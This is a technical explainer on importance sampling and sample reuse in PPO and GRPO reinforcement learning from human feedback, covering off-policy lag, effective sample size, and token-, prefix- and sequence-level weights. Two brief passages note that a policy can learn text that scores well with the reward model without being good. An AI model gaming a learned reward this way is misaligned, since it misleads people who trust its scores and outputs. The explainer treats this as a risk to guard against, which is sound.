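# Importance sampling and sample reuse in PPO-style reinforcement learning from human feedback

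## How RLHF generates samples and why they are reused

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

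Generating responses usually takes most of the time in an RLHF run, so it is wasteful to learn from each batch only once. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most associated with RLHF, can take several optimiser steps from each batch. After the first step, the model differs from the one that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this with importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. The correction works well only when the two versions of the model are close, so its accuracy depends on how the run generates and reuses responses.

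### One iteration of the loop

The run starts from a model trained with supervised learning to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the *policy*. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference policy*, stays in memory for comparison.

Each iteration begins with a batch of prompts. InstructGPT's training used batches of 512, from a pool of about 31,000 prompts that customers had submitted to OpenAI. For each prompt, the policy computes probabilities for the first token. The software samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the policy again for the next token, until it samples an end marker or the text reaches a length limit (1,000 tokens for InstructGPT). The finished text is a *response*. The software also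 stores the log-probability of each sampled token, because later updates depend on how likely the response was when it was generated.

The reward model then takes the prompt and response together and outputs a single number. Because that number is only a prediction of what people would like, a policy under strong optimisation tends to find text that scores well without being good. To limit this, the system subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The penalty is a coefficient β times the log of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Averaged over responses, this log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If training had made each token in a 300-token response 5% more probable, the log ratio would be about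 14.6 and the penalty about 0.29 points of reward.

A *sample* consists of a prompt, one response to it and the reward for that response. The reward is hard to learn from on its own, since a score of 9 is poor on a prompt where the model usually gets 10. So the system subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, and calls the difference the *advantage*. In PPO the baseline comes from a *critic*, another network that learns to predict reward. Finally, in a step called an *update*, the optimiser changes the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists four models in a full iteration: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference policy. Only the policy and the critic change during the run.

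### The objective and its gradient

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, π_θ for the policy with weights θ, and R(x, y) for the reward model's score. The run tries to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

an average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The ideal policy for this objective has a simple formula, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write out: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(R/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible response. The run has to climb towards it, estimating the gradient from whatever responses it has drawn.

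There is a snag in taking that gradient, which is that the weights determine which responses turn up in the average. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way round it, the identity ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the gradient back into an average over sampled responses:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\big(\tilde R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

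Here R̃ is the reward after the KL penalty, b(x) is the baseline, and y_t is the t-th token of the response. Each term in the sum is the direction in weight space that makes one token more probable, and the bracketed factor in front sets the size and sign of the step. Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

Subtracting b(x) does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one whatever the model's weights are. Any change to the weights that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely by the same total. Since the baseline depends only on the prompt, it multiplies the gradient of every response's log-probability by the same factor, and the resulting terms cancel on average when the policy itself samples the responses.

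The baseline changes how noisy the gradient estimate is. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability one half, with rewards of 10 and 9, and the only adjustable weight is the probability of the better response. The true gradient is 1. Without a baseline, drawing the better response gives an estimate of +20 and drawing the worse one gives −18. These average to 1, but each is far from the true value. With a baseline of 9.5, either draw gives exactly 1.

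### A token or a whole response as the action

There are two ways to describe text generation in terms of the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. One treats each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action appends a token. Every token can then have its own reward and advantage. In the scheme Shen and colleagues describe, each token carries its own share of the KL penalty, and the final token also receives the reward model's score. The critic predicts the remaining reward from each partial response, and this spreads credit back to earlier tokens.

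The alternative treats the whole response as a single action, with one reward and one advantage shared by all its tokens (textbooks call such a one-step problem a bandit). Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, REINFORCE gives the same gradient under both treatments when every token gets the same advantage. The choice matters for credit assignment and, once a run reuses responses, for whether the importance sampling correction applies to single tokens or to whole responses. Practice can mix the two, as when Ouyang and colleagues describe their setup as a bandit but apply the KL penalty token by token.

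PPO usually treats each token as a separate action. It multiplies each token's advantage by an *importance ratio*, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the response was generated. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio further once it has passed a set limit in the direction the advantage favours. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, so most questions about sample reuse apply to both methods.

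### How a batch stops being on-policy

The REINFORCE formula averages over responses from the current policy, the version of the model being updated. The *behaviour policy* is the version that generated a given response. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls training *on-policy* when the two policies are identical and *off-policy* when they differ. The *lag* is the number of updates between them.

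A run can go off-policy without using any response twice. InstructGPT's training randomly split each batch of 512 responses into eight *minibatches* of 64 and made one update from each. It went through the batch once, a single *inner epoch*, and then discarded it. The first minibatch was on-policy. The policy had been updated seven times before the eighth, so those 64 responses had a lag of seven updates. The average lag across the batch was 3.5. A second inner epoch would have produced lags of eight to fifteen.

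People accept this because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, generation time depends more on the length of the responses than on their number. With enough hardware, a large batch takes little longer to generate than a small one, and splitting it up gives more updates for the same wait. Lambert (2026) discusses the resulting compromise at length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These algorithms are derived as on-policy methods, but Lambert writes that most are "applied slightly off-policy in practice", commonly with one to four gradient steps per batch.

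Making only one update per batch avoids lag from minibatches. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this with both PPO and GRPO, but its runs also generated responses during training, which can introduce lag in another way.

In the standard PPO loop for language models, as Shen and colleagues describe it, the system computes rewards, KL penalties and advantages once, when it collects the batch, and holds them fixed through all the inner epochs. The importance ratio adjusts for how likely the current policy is to write a token, but it doesn't update the token's advantage, which still measures how good the token was relative to the return expected under the older policy.

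### Three practices that go by the name of reuse

Some kinds of sample reuse are much riskier than others. The least risky is to repeat a prompt and generate a new response each time. InstructGPT's run collected 256,000 responses from about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt was used about eight times. This makes a limited supply of prompts go further and creates no mismatch between policies, but it doesn't reduce the number of responses to generate.

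With extra inner epochs, the run uses each response in two or more optimiser steps before discarding it. This increases the lag between the policy that generated the response and the policy being trained, but the lag stays bounded by the number of updates per batch.

Replay takes reuse further by storing responses and training on them in later iterations, when the policy may be hundreds of updates away from the one that generated them. Extra epochs and replay both aim to increase *sample utilisation*, the amount of learning from each generated response.

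Replay can save a lot of time. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports timings on eight H100 GPUs for merging several expert models into one, a task in which the model learns from the experts rather than from human preferences. A training step with fresh responses took 353 seconds on average, and generating the responses took 336 seconds, with the previous update running at the same time. A step that read logged responses from storage took 110 seconds. Replay therefore allows about three times as many steps per hour, but learning speeds up by a similar factor only if the model learns nearly as much from a step on old responses as from a step on new ones.

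### Why generation dominates the cost

A response of a thousand tokens needs a thousand passes through the model, one after another, because each token depends on those before it. Scoring and training can process all the tokens in parallel because the response already exists. The analysis in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this sequential dependence as the main bottleneck in both PPO and GRPO. It also leaves GPUs partly idle. *OPPO* (2025), a study of PPO-based RLHF, reports GPU utilisation below 40% during generation.

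Uneven response lengths slow generation further, because a run that waits for the whole batch has to wait for its longest response. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 99% of responses were complete within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds.

Wang and colleagues report that generation takes more than 68.4% of total time in RLHF with a reward model and a critic. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collect figures for reasoning models from about 70% to over 90%. Their own measurements used shorter, production-style responses and gave 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning.

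The share of time spent on generation depends heavily on response length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models on automatically checked answers. In the main stage, generation took 373 of a median 462 seconds per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 770 of 889 for the 30-billion-parameter model. In a short earlier stage, generation took only 23% of the larger model's time, while training took 41%.

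These numbers give a rough estimate of how much time reuse adds. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model had made a second pass over each batch, and assume pessimistically that this doubled the time spent on everything except generation. The step would have grown from 462 to 551 seconds, about 19% longer for twice as many updates. For the larger model in the early stage, a second pass would have added around 41%. The case for extra epochs is therefore much stronger when responses are long than when they are short.

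### Human preferences and verifiable rewards

Lambert distinguishes RLHF from a newer method, reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests. The algorithms and the rest of the loop are the same. Checking can also be very fast. In the early stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing the rewards for 150 steps took about eleven seconds in total, whereas a reward model has to make a separate pass over every response.

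The important difference from RLHF is that reasoning runs reward correct answers, which stay correct however hard the policy optimises for them. Lambert notes that many of these runs switch the KL penalty off entirely. RLHF uses a reward model, a learned stand-in for human judgement with errors that a policy can exploit. Another update on the same responses then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even where the score is wrong, and measured reward can go on rising while the writing gets worse.

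Much of the recent work on sample reuse comes from mathematics and code, where rewards are verifiable, so not all of its findings may carry over to RLHF. Findings about noisy or exploding importance ratios should transfer fairly well, because the ratios depend on the two versions of the policy and not directly on where the reward comes from. Findings about how many updates per response give the best final model are less likely to transfer, because a run with verifiable rewards has no reward model to over-optimise.

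## Reweighting a response that an earlier policy wrote

The REINFORCE gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, but after the first update on a batch, all the responses in that batch come from an earlier policy. Averaging them with equal weight would bias the gradient estimate, and adding more responses from the same earlier policy would not remove the bias. Importance sampling keeps the old responses but changes how much each one counts.

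### The identity and its condition

Write μ for the behaviour policy, π for the current policy, and f(y) for whatever the run wants to average, such as a response's reward or its contribution to the gradient. For a given prompt,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]&=\sum_y \pi(y)\,f(y)\\&=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)\,f(y)],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.\end{aligned}$$

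The second line multiplies and divides by μ(y), so μ(y) must be positive wherever π(y)f(y) is non-zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo* lecture slides). Requiring μ to be positive wherever π is positive is safer, because the identity then holds for every f.

Language models meet this condition in principle because their final layer gives every token nonzero probability, but sampling settings can break it. Top-p sampling, for example, discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, so the generator can never produce some responses that may still have nonzero probability under the current policy.

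Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The behaviour policy gave each a probability of 0.5, and after further training the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The unweighted average reward of the old responses tends to 0.5. The weighted average tends to 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, which is the current policy's true mean reward.

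### Effective sample size

Unequal weights cost precision. In a typical batch of 100 responses from this example, 50 have a weight of 1.6 and supply 80% of the total weight, while the other 50 supply 20%. The *effective sample size* (ESS) turns this imbalance into a number of responses:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The ESS is n when all n weights are equal, and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the others combined. Here it is 100²/136, or about 74 responses.

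The formula comes from a calculation that Owen sets out. If the weights are fixed and the quantities being averaged are independent with variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²/ESS. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to policy gradients, where the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly the variance of one response's contribution divided by the ESS, if the contributions correlate only weakly with the weights. ESS therefore measures sample utilisation. A run that generates 512 responses and has an effective fraction of 74% gets a gradient about as noisy as 376 fresh responses would give.

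The effective fraction also measures the distance between the two policies. The average weight under μ is always 1, because μ(y) cancels and the probabilities π(y) add up to one. The variance of the weights is therefore the average of w² minus 1, and this is the definition of the chi-squared divergence χ²(π‖μ). For a large batch,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n}\approx\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

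In the example, the average of w² is 1.36, the divergence is 0.36, and the effective fraction is 1/1.36, or 74%. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes through these steps for language models and derives that the effective fraction is at most exp(−KL), where KL is the KL divergence. The KL divergence in the example is 0.19, which gives a limit of 82%.

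### When effective sample size misleads

The effective sample size formula uses only the weights, not the reward, although the precision of an estimate depends on how the weights are related to the quantity being averaged. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the approximations behind the formula and conclude that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable estimate of the quantity it is meant to approximate.

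In the two-response example, the formula values an old response at 74% of a fresh one, whether we are estimating the mean reward or the gradient. Both figures are far off. An estimate of the mean reward from one response has a variance of 0.16 if the response is fresh and 0.64 if it is old and weighted, so an old response is worth only a quarter as much as a fresh one. For the gradient, old responses are worth more than fresh ones. Suppose the model's only adjustable parameter is the probability of the better response, and the baseline is 0.8. Fresh responses then give gradient estimates of 0.25 or 4, while weighted old responses give 0.4 or 1.6. Both average to the true value of 1, but the variance is 2.25 for fresh responses and 0.36 for old ones, because the old policy produced the worse response more often and that response contributes most of the gradient.

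In tests with normal distributions, Elvira and colleagues found that the formula can err in both directions. When they shifted the mean of the sampling distribution away from the target's, the formula always overestimated the true ESS, and the gap grew with the shift. When they made the sampling distribution wider than the target, the formula sometimes underestimated the true ESS, so a low figure is a warning but does not prove that the estimate is poor.

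The formula also never gives less than 1, even when the true variance is infinite. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit cannot have infinite variance if the condition above holds, but its weights can vary so widely that a batch of practical size behaves as though the variance were infinite. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a heavy-tailed curve to the largest weights and reports that the ordinary ESS is highly unreliable once the fitted tail index exceeds 1/2, where the curve's variance becomes infinite.

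ESS also doesn't account for repeated responses. A hundred copies of the same response have equal weights, so their ESS is 100, however little they teach the model. The derivation of ESS also assumes that every sample comes from one distribution, but a batch can mix responses from several versions of the policy.

Training software can add another error by computing the ESS after capping large weights, as verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025), part of an open-source library for reinforcement learning, does. For a batch with 99 weights of 1 and one weight of 100, the raw ESS is about 4, but with verl's default cap of 2 the logged figure would correspond to about 99. That figure correctly describes how evenly the run spreads the weights it applies, but it doesn't show the bias that the cap introduces or the mismatch that made the cap necessary.

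### How length multiplies the variance

The weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose those ratios are independent. The expected square of the product is then the product of the expected squares, which gives the formula that Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1+\chi_t^2\right)-1,$$

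where χ²_t is the average chi-squared divergence at token t and T is the number of tokens. If every token has a divergence of 0.001, its ratio typically strays from 1 by about 3%. The effect on the whole response depends on its length:

| Tokens in the response | Average squared weight | Effective fraction of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.35 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 20.1 | 5% |
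| 10,000 | about 21,900 | 0.005% |

To keep half of the batch effective with 10,000-token responses, the per-token ratios could deviate from 1 by only about 0.8%. Li and Liu (2025) give the same exponential growth for the variance of whole-response weighting, which they describe as unbiased. PPO weights each token by only its own ratio, which avoids the product but introduces some bias.

Independence is a simplification, since an update that makes one phrase more likely tends to affect related phrases. Still, when Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, they observed that the variance of the accumulated log ratio did grow along the response.

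In the 10,000-token case, the log of the weight is a sum of many small terms, so it is roughly normal, with a mean of −5 and a variance of 10. The median response has a weight of about 0.007, but the average is still 1 because a few responses have very large weights. Half of the expected total comes from responses with weights above 148, which make up fewer than one in a thousand. About two-thirds of batches of 512 would contain none of them. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, use the same mechanism to prove that importance sampling can fail badly with too few samples, by constructing a quantity that changes only in the high-weight region, which a small batch is unlikely to reach.

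The number of responses needed is less certain than the table suggests. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that under fairly general conditions it is approximately exp(KL). For small differences between policies, the KL divergence per token is about half the chi-squared divergence per token, so the KL divergence of the 10,000-token response is about 5 and exp(KL) is about 150. The chi-squared calculation gives 21,900. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the gap to rare, very large weights, which dominate the chi-squared divergence but affect the KL divergence less because it averages the logarithms of the weights. The ESS can therefore exaggerate how fast the need for samples grows. But exp(KL) is not a good target for the batch size either. Owen calculates that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem guarantees an error below 0.025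 with 95% confidence only with more than 6.55 trillion times exp(KL) samples.

Length also matters when reading a run's logs. In *Rollout Correction*, the user guide to verl's correction tools, Li (2025) suggests a warning when the token-level chi-squared divergence exceeds 1. That threshold is a thousand times the value in the table, so a run that weights whole responses could have an effective fraction near zero without triggering the warning. Li also suggests a warning when the effective fraction falls below 0.3, which is more useful here if the software computes the fraction from whole-response weights before capping them.

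Metrics with the same name can also differ between libraries. In verl, the sequence-level chi-squared divergence uses the product of the token ratios. Another training library, swift, uses their geometric mean, according to its documentation page *training inference mismatch*. For the 1,000-token response in the table, verl's formula gives about 1.7 and swift's gives roughly zero.

### What reweighting cannot recover

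The weights correct the bias from using old responses, but they add no information. A second pass over 512 responses reuses the same samples, with the same sampling noise and any errors in their reward scores, so an effective fraction of 74% does not make it equivalent to 376 new responses.

Reweighting also can't recover a kind of response that the batch doesn't contain. Suppose the behaviour policy uses a certain approach to a problem once in 1,000 responses, and the current policy uses it once in ten. Each such response would have a weight of 100. But 94% of batches of 64 contain no such response, and in those batches the estimate leaves out a tenth of what the current policy does. If the ratio is the same for all other responses, their weights are all about 0.9, so the effective fraction computed from such a batch is 100%. The true figure, from the chi-squared divergence, is 9%. The only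 clue is that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, and in a real batch noise could easily hide a gap of that size.

Owen gives an example in which a sampler made this kind of error worse by adapting to its own results. It was estimating the probability that the larger of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Two regions contribute equally to this probability, one for each variable. The sampler moved towards one region, drew more and more samples there, and arrived at about half the correct answer. In RLHF, when a kind of response is missing, the remedy is to generate new responses with the current policy, which makes the approach in the example above 100 times easier to find.

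### Self-normalised weights

Plain importance sampling multiplies each value by its weight and divides the total by the number of responses. The *self-normalised* version divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat f=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Statisticians often need this form because they know the target distribution only up to a constant. A language model gives exact probabilities, so in RLHF the appeal is stability. If a batch contains two responses from the earlier example and both are the better one, the plain estimate of the mean reward is 1.6, although no response can earn more than 1. If the batch has one of each, the estimate is 0.8, and if both are the worse one, it is 0. Weighted by the probability of each batch, these estimates average to the correct 0.8. The self-normalised estimates are 1, 0.8 and 0, which stay within the range of possible rewards but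 average 0.65.

This bias is inversely proportional to the batch size, and with 64 responses it is about 0.003. Sanz-Alonso and Wang give a general upper bound of 4(1 + χ²)/N on the bias for quantities between −1 and 1, where N is the number of responses. For 512 responses and a χ² divergence of 0.36, the bound is about 0.011. For the 10,000-token responses in the table, it exceeds 170, which is too large to be informative. Normalising over very few responses also weakens the correction, and with a single response the weight is always 1.

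Self-normalisation can greatly reduce the variance. In large batches from the two-response example, it lowers the variance per response from 0.64 to 0.10, which is below the 0.16 of fresh responses. The example is favourable because the old policy's even split happens to be the best sampling distribution for this estimate, according to a rule that Owen quotes. Elvira and colleagues note that neither version has the lower variance in general.

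Li documents an option in verl, off by default, that rescales the weights to an average of 1 in each batch after capping them. Rescaling removes the clue to missing responses described above, so it helps to check the average first. verl logs the average after capping the weights but before rescaling them.

### Computing the ratio

During an update, the current policy computes a new log-probability for each response token in a single forward pass over the prompt and response. The ratio for a token is the exponential of its new log-probability minus the one stored at generation. If a token's log-probability has risen from −2.30 to −2.25, its ratio is exp(0.05), or about 1.05. The stored values stay fixed, and the software recomputes the ratio at every update as the policy changes.

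For a whole response, the software adds up the per-token differences in log probability, then exponentiates the sum. Multiplying the probabilities directly would fail because the product can be too small for an ordinary 32-bit number. For example, a 1,000-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has an overall probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. verl also limits the summed log ratio to between −20 and 20, so no weight can exceed about 485 million, even before the run applies its own cap.

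verl treats these weights as constants when it computes the gradient. PPO differentiates the ratio itself. The two approaches agree until clipping takes effect, because the gradient of w is w times the gradient of log π, so each response's step is its ordinary REINFORCE step multiplied by its weight.

Reweighting adds little computation or memory. Training already needs the forward pass, and storing one 32-bit number per token takes about 2 megabytes for 512 responses of 1,000 tokens each. Li puts the overhead of verl's correction at 1–3% of computation and about 1% of the model's memory.

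Recomputing the old log-probabilities with the training software before the first update takes more computation. A run may do this because the generation software may give slightly different values. It requires another forward pass over the whole batch, which is roughly a third of the arithmetic of one training pass. Li also describes a faster mode that skips this step and uses the values stored during generation.

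## Weighting by token, by prefix or by whole response

Every scheme for weighting reused responses starts with each token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The schemes differ in which of these ratios they multiply together and whether they then take a root to bring the product closer to 1. These choices determine how much of the shift between the two policies the weights correct for and how much noise they add.

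### Five ways to combine the ratios

PPO and GRPO weight each token t by its own ratio, r_t. CTPO (cumulative token policy optimisation), from Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the ratios over the *prefix*, the response up to and including token t, to get r_1⋯r_t. The textbook weight from the previous section multiplies them over the whole response of T tokens, to get r_1⋯r_T. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), from Zheng, Liu and colleagues' *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), takes the geometric mean over the whole response, (r_1⋯r_T)^(1/T). PNPO (prefix-normalised policy optimisation), from *Reusing Rollouts under Policy Lag* (2026), takes the geometric mean over the prefix, (r_1⋯r_t)^(1/t).

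The table applies all five to a 100-token response whose first 50 tokens have a ratio of 1.02 and whose last 50 have a ratio of 0.98.

| Weight on token t | Formula | Token 50 | Token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token (PPO, GRPO) | $r_t$ | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Prefix product (CTPO) | $\prod_{i=1}^{t} r_i$ | 2.69 | 0.98 |
| Whole-response product | $\prod_{i=1}^{T} r_i$ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Whole-response geometric mean (GSPO) | $\left(\prod_{i=1}^{T} r_i\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
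| Prefix geometric mean (PNPO) | $\left(\prod_{i=1}^{t} r_i\right)^{1/t}$ | 1.02 | 0.9998 |

The current policy is 2.69 times as likely as the behaviour policy to write the first 50 tokens, and only the prefix product reflects this. The whole-response product is 0.98 at every token because the ratios in the second half nearly cancel those in the first, leaving 50 pairs that each multiply to 1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996. At token 100 the single-token ratio equals the two products, but it would be 0.98 whatever the ratios of the other 99 tokens were. The geometric means stay near 1 because they always lie between the smallest and largest ratios they average, here 0.98 and 1.02.

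### What the single-token ratio leaves out

The single-token ratio ignores how likely the current policy was to reach that point in the response. Suppose the policy begins each response by choosing one of two approaches to a problem. The behaviour policy chose each half the time, the current policy chooses the first 80% of the time, and training has changed nothing else. Every later token then has a ratio of 1, so PPO gives the text after either choice the same weight. The correct weights are 1.6 for text after the first choice and 0.4 for text after the second.

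This mismatch has no upper limit. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) constructs a two-token response in which the second token's ratio is unremarkable but the current policy almost never writes the first token. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' prefix distributions can then be arbitrarily large. The response has a negative advantage, so training keeps lowering the second token's probability in a context that the current policy now rarely produces.

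PPO can tolerate the omission when the policies are close. Write each ratio as 1 + δ_t, where δ_t is small, and expand the whole-response product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j+\cdots$$

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues show that keeping only the first two terms turns the whole-response objective into the single-token one, apart from a constant. The two objectives have equal gradients when the policies are identical, and the gradients differ more as the products of the δs grow. For the first 50 tokens in the table, the first two terms give 2.00, but the product is 2.69. If the ratios were 1.002 instead of 1.02, the first two terms would give 1.100 and the product would be 1.105, so making the shift ten times smaller reduces the error by a factor of more than 100.

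The derivation replaces the classical theory's separate advantage for each action with one reward for the whole response. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this adaptation is legitimate.

The approximation is worse for longer responses because the number of neglected pairs grows with the square of the length. A 100-token response has 4,950 pairs, and a 4,000-token response has about eight million. Li and Liu find that the bias of single-token weighting can grow as T², which they consider tolerable when the policy's own updates are the only source of mismatch and clipping keeps them small.

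Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) quantify the problem in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound on how far PPO's surrogate can misjudge the improvement in reward is T(T − 1)D, where T is the number of tokens in the response and D is the largest KL divergence at any token. With D at 0.0001, this bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens but 1,677 for 4,096. At 4,096 tokens, even their tightest bound is 4.1, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1, and it assumes a total KL divergence of only 0.01 over the response. These are worst cases, and many runs with responses of thousands of tokens train well on single-token ratios, though without a useful guarantee.

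### What the prefix product corrects

Zhang and colleagues prove that the prefix product corrects each token's gradient term exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t}r_i\Big)A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

The proof applies the importance sampling identity to the prefix alone. The advantage A_t and the gradient depend only on the prompt and the tokens up to t, so later tokens need no correction. The whole-response product also includes the ratios of all the later tokens. Given the prefix, the product of those later ratios averages 1, so including it adds noise without changing the term's average.

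They also show that the prefix product has a lower variance than the whole-response product at every position before the end, provided that the policies differ at some later point the behaviour policy can reach. The token ratios don't have to be independent, but if they are, the variance formula from the previous section gives the size of the reduction. For a 1,000-token response with a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token, the variance of the prefix product is 0.11 at token 100, 1.46 at token 900 and 1.72 at the last token, where the prefix is the whole response. Precup, Sutton and Singh used prefix products in 2000 to evaluate one policy with data from another.

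The first result requires an advantage that depends only on the text up to token t, and the right-hand side is the true policy gradient only if A_t is the current policy's own advantage. A critic could supply this if it stayed accurate after every policy update. CTPO has no critic, so like GRPO it gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on the reward for the finished response. That reward also depends on the tokens after t, which the behaviour policy generated. Weighting by the prefix product therefore estimates the value of a response that the current policy begins and the behaviour policy finishes.

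Suppose that after choosing an approach, the old policy reached the right answer 50% of the time, while the current policy would reach it 80% of the time. Prefix weights credit the choice of approach with a 50% success rate. The whole-response product would credit it with 80%, though with more noise. The prefix weight still has lower variance, but this is less useful here because the gradient term may not, since it contains a reward that varies with the later tokens.

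CTPO's published objective multiplies the advantage by the prefix product without treating the earlier ratios as constants. Unless the software holds them fixed during differentiation, each token's advantage also contributes to the gradients of all the tokens before it. With a single advantage for a 100-token response, the first token would receive 100 times the weight of the last, even before the first update. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, finds that this effect of later advantages on earlier tokens disappears at the starting policy only if the advantages average zero after every prefix. Subtracting a group's mean reward doesn't achieve that, because some prefixes lead to higher average rewards than others.

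### GSPO and the geometric mean

Zheng and colleagues give two arguments for GSPO. The reward applies to a whole response, so they think the weight should too. They also argue that a single-token ratio is based on one draw from each next-token distribution, so it adds noise and fails to correct the distribution. The second argument is overstated, because one draw per position gives a correction for that token that is noisy but still right on average over the batch. The systematic error in single-token weighting comes from leaving out the ratios for the earlier tokens.

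GSPO's geometric mean is a biased importance weight. *ReSPO* (2026) derives the distribution it corresponds to, a blend of the old policy μ and the current policy π proportional to μ^(1−1/T) π^(1/T) for a response of T tokens. For a 100-token response, this blend is 1% of the way from the old policy to the current one, measured in log-probability, and it is closer still to the old policy for longer responses. The geometric mean also removes the effect of length on the ratio between the two policies. If every token's ratio is 1.01, the current policy is 2.7 times as likely as the old one to write a 100-token response and about 21,000 times as likely to write a 1,000-token response, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01.

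GSPO therefore reweights very little. It gives every token in a response the same weight, and its clipping keeps or drops whole responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested which of the two matters by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with and without GSPO's weights, keeping the whole-response clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This was a preliminary test on one model, but the result is consistent with the algebra, because removing weights that are all close to 1 should make little difference.

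The main evidence for GSPO comes from the same family of models. Zheng and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, made four updates from each batch, and used an automatic verifier to supply the rewards. With the same amount of computation and number of prompts, GSPO reached higher training reward than GRPO and scored better on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and on the programming benchmarks LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. They report these results only as curves, with no table of final scores. GSPO learned faster even though its clipping excluded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO's.

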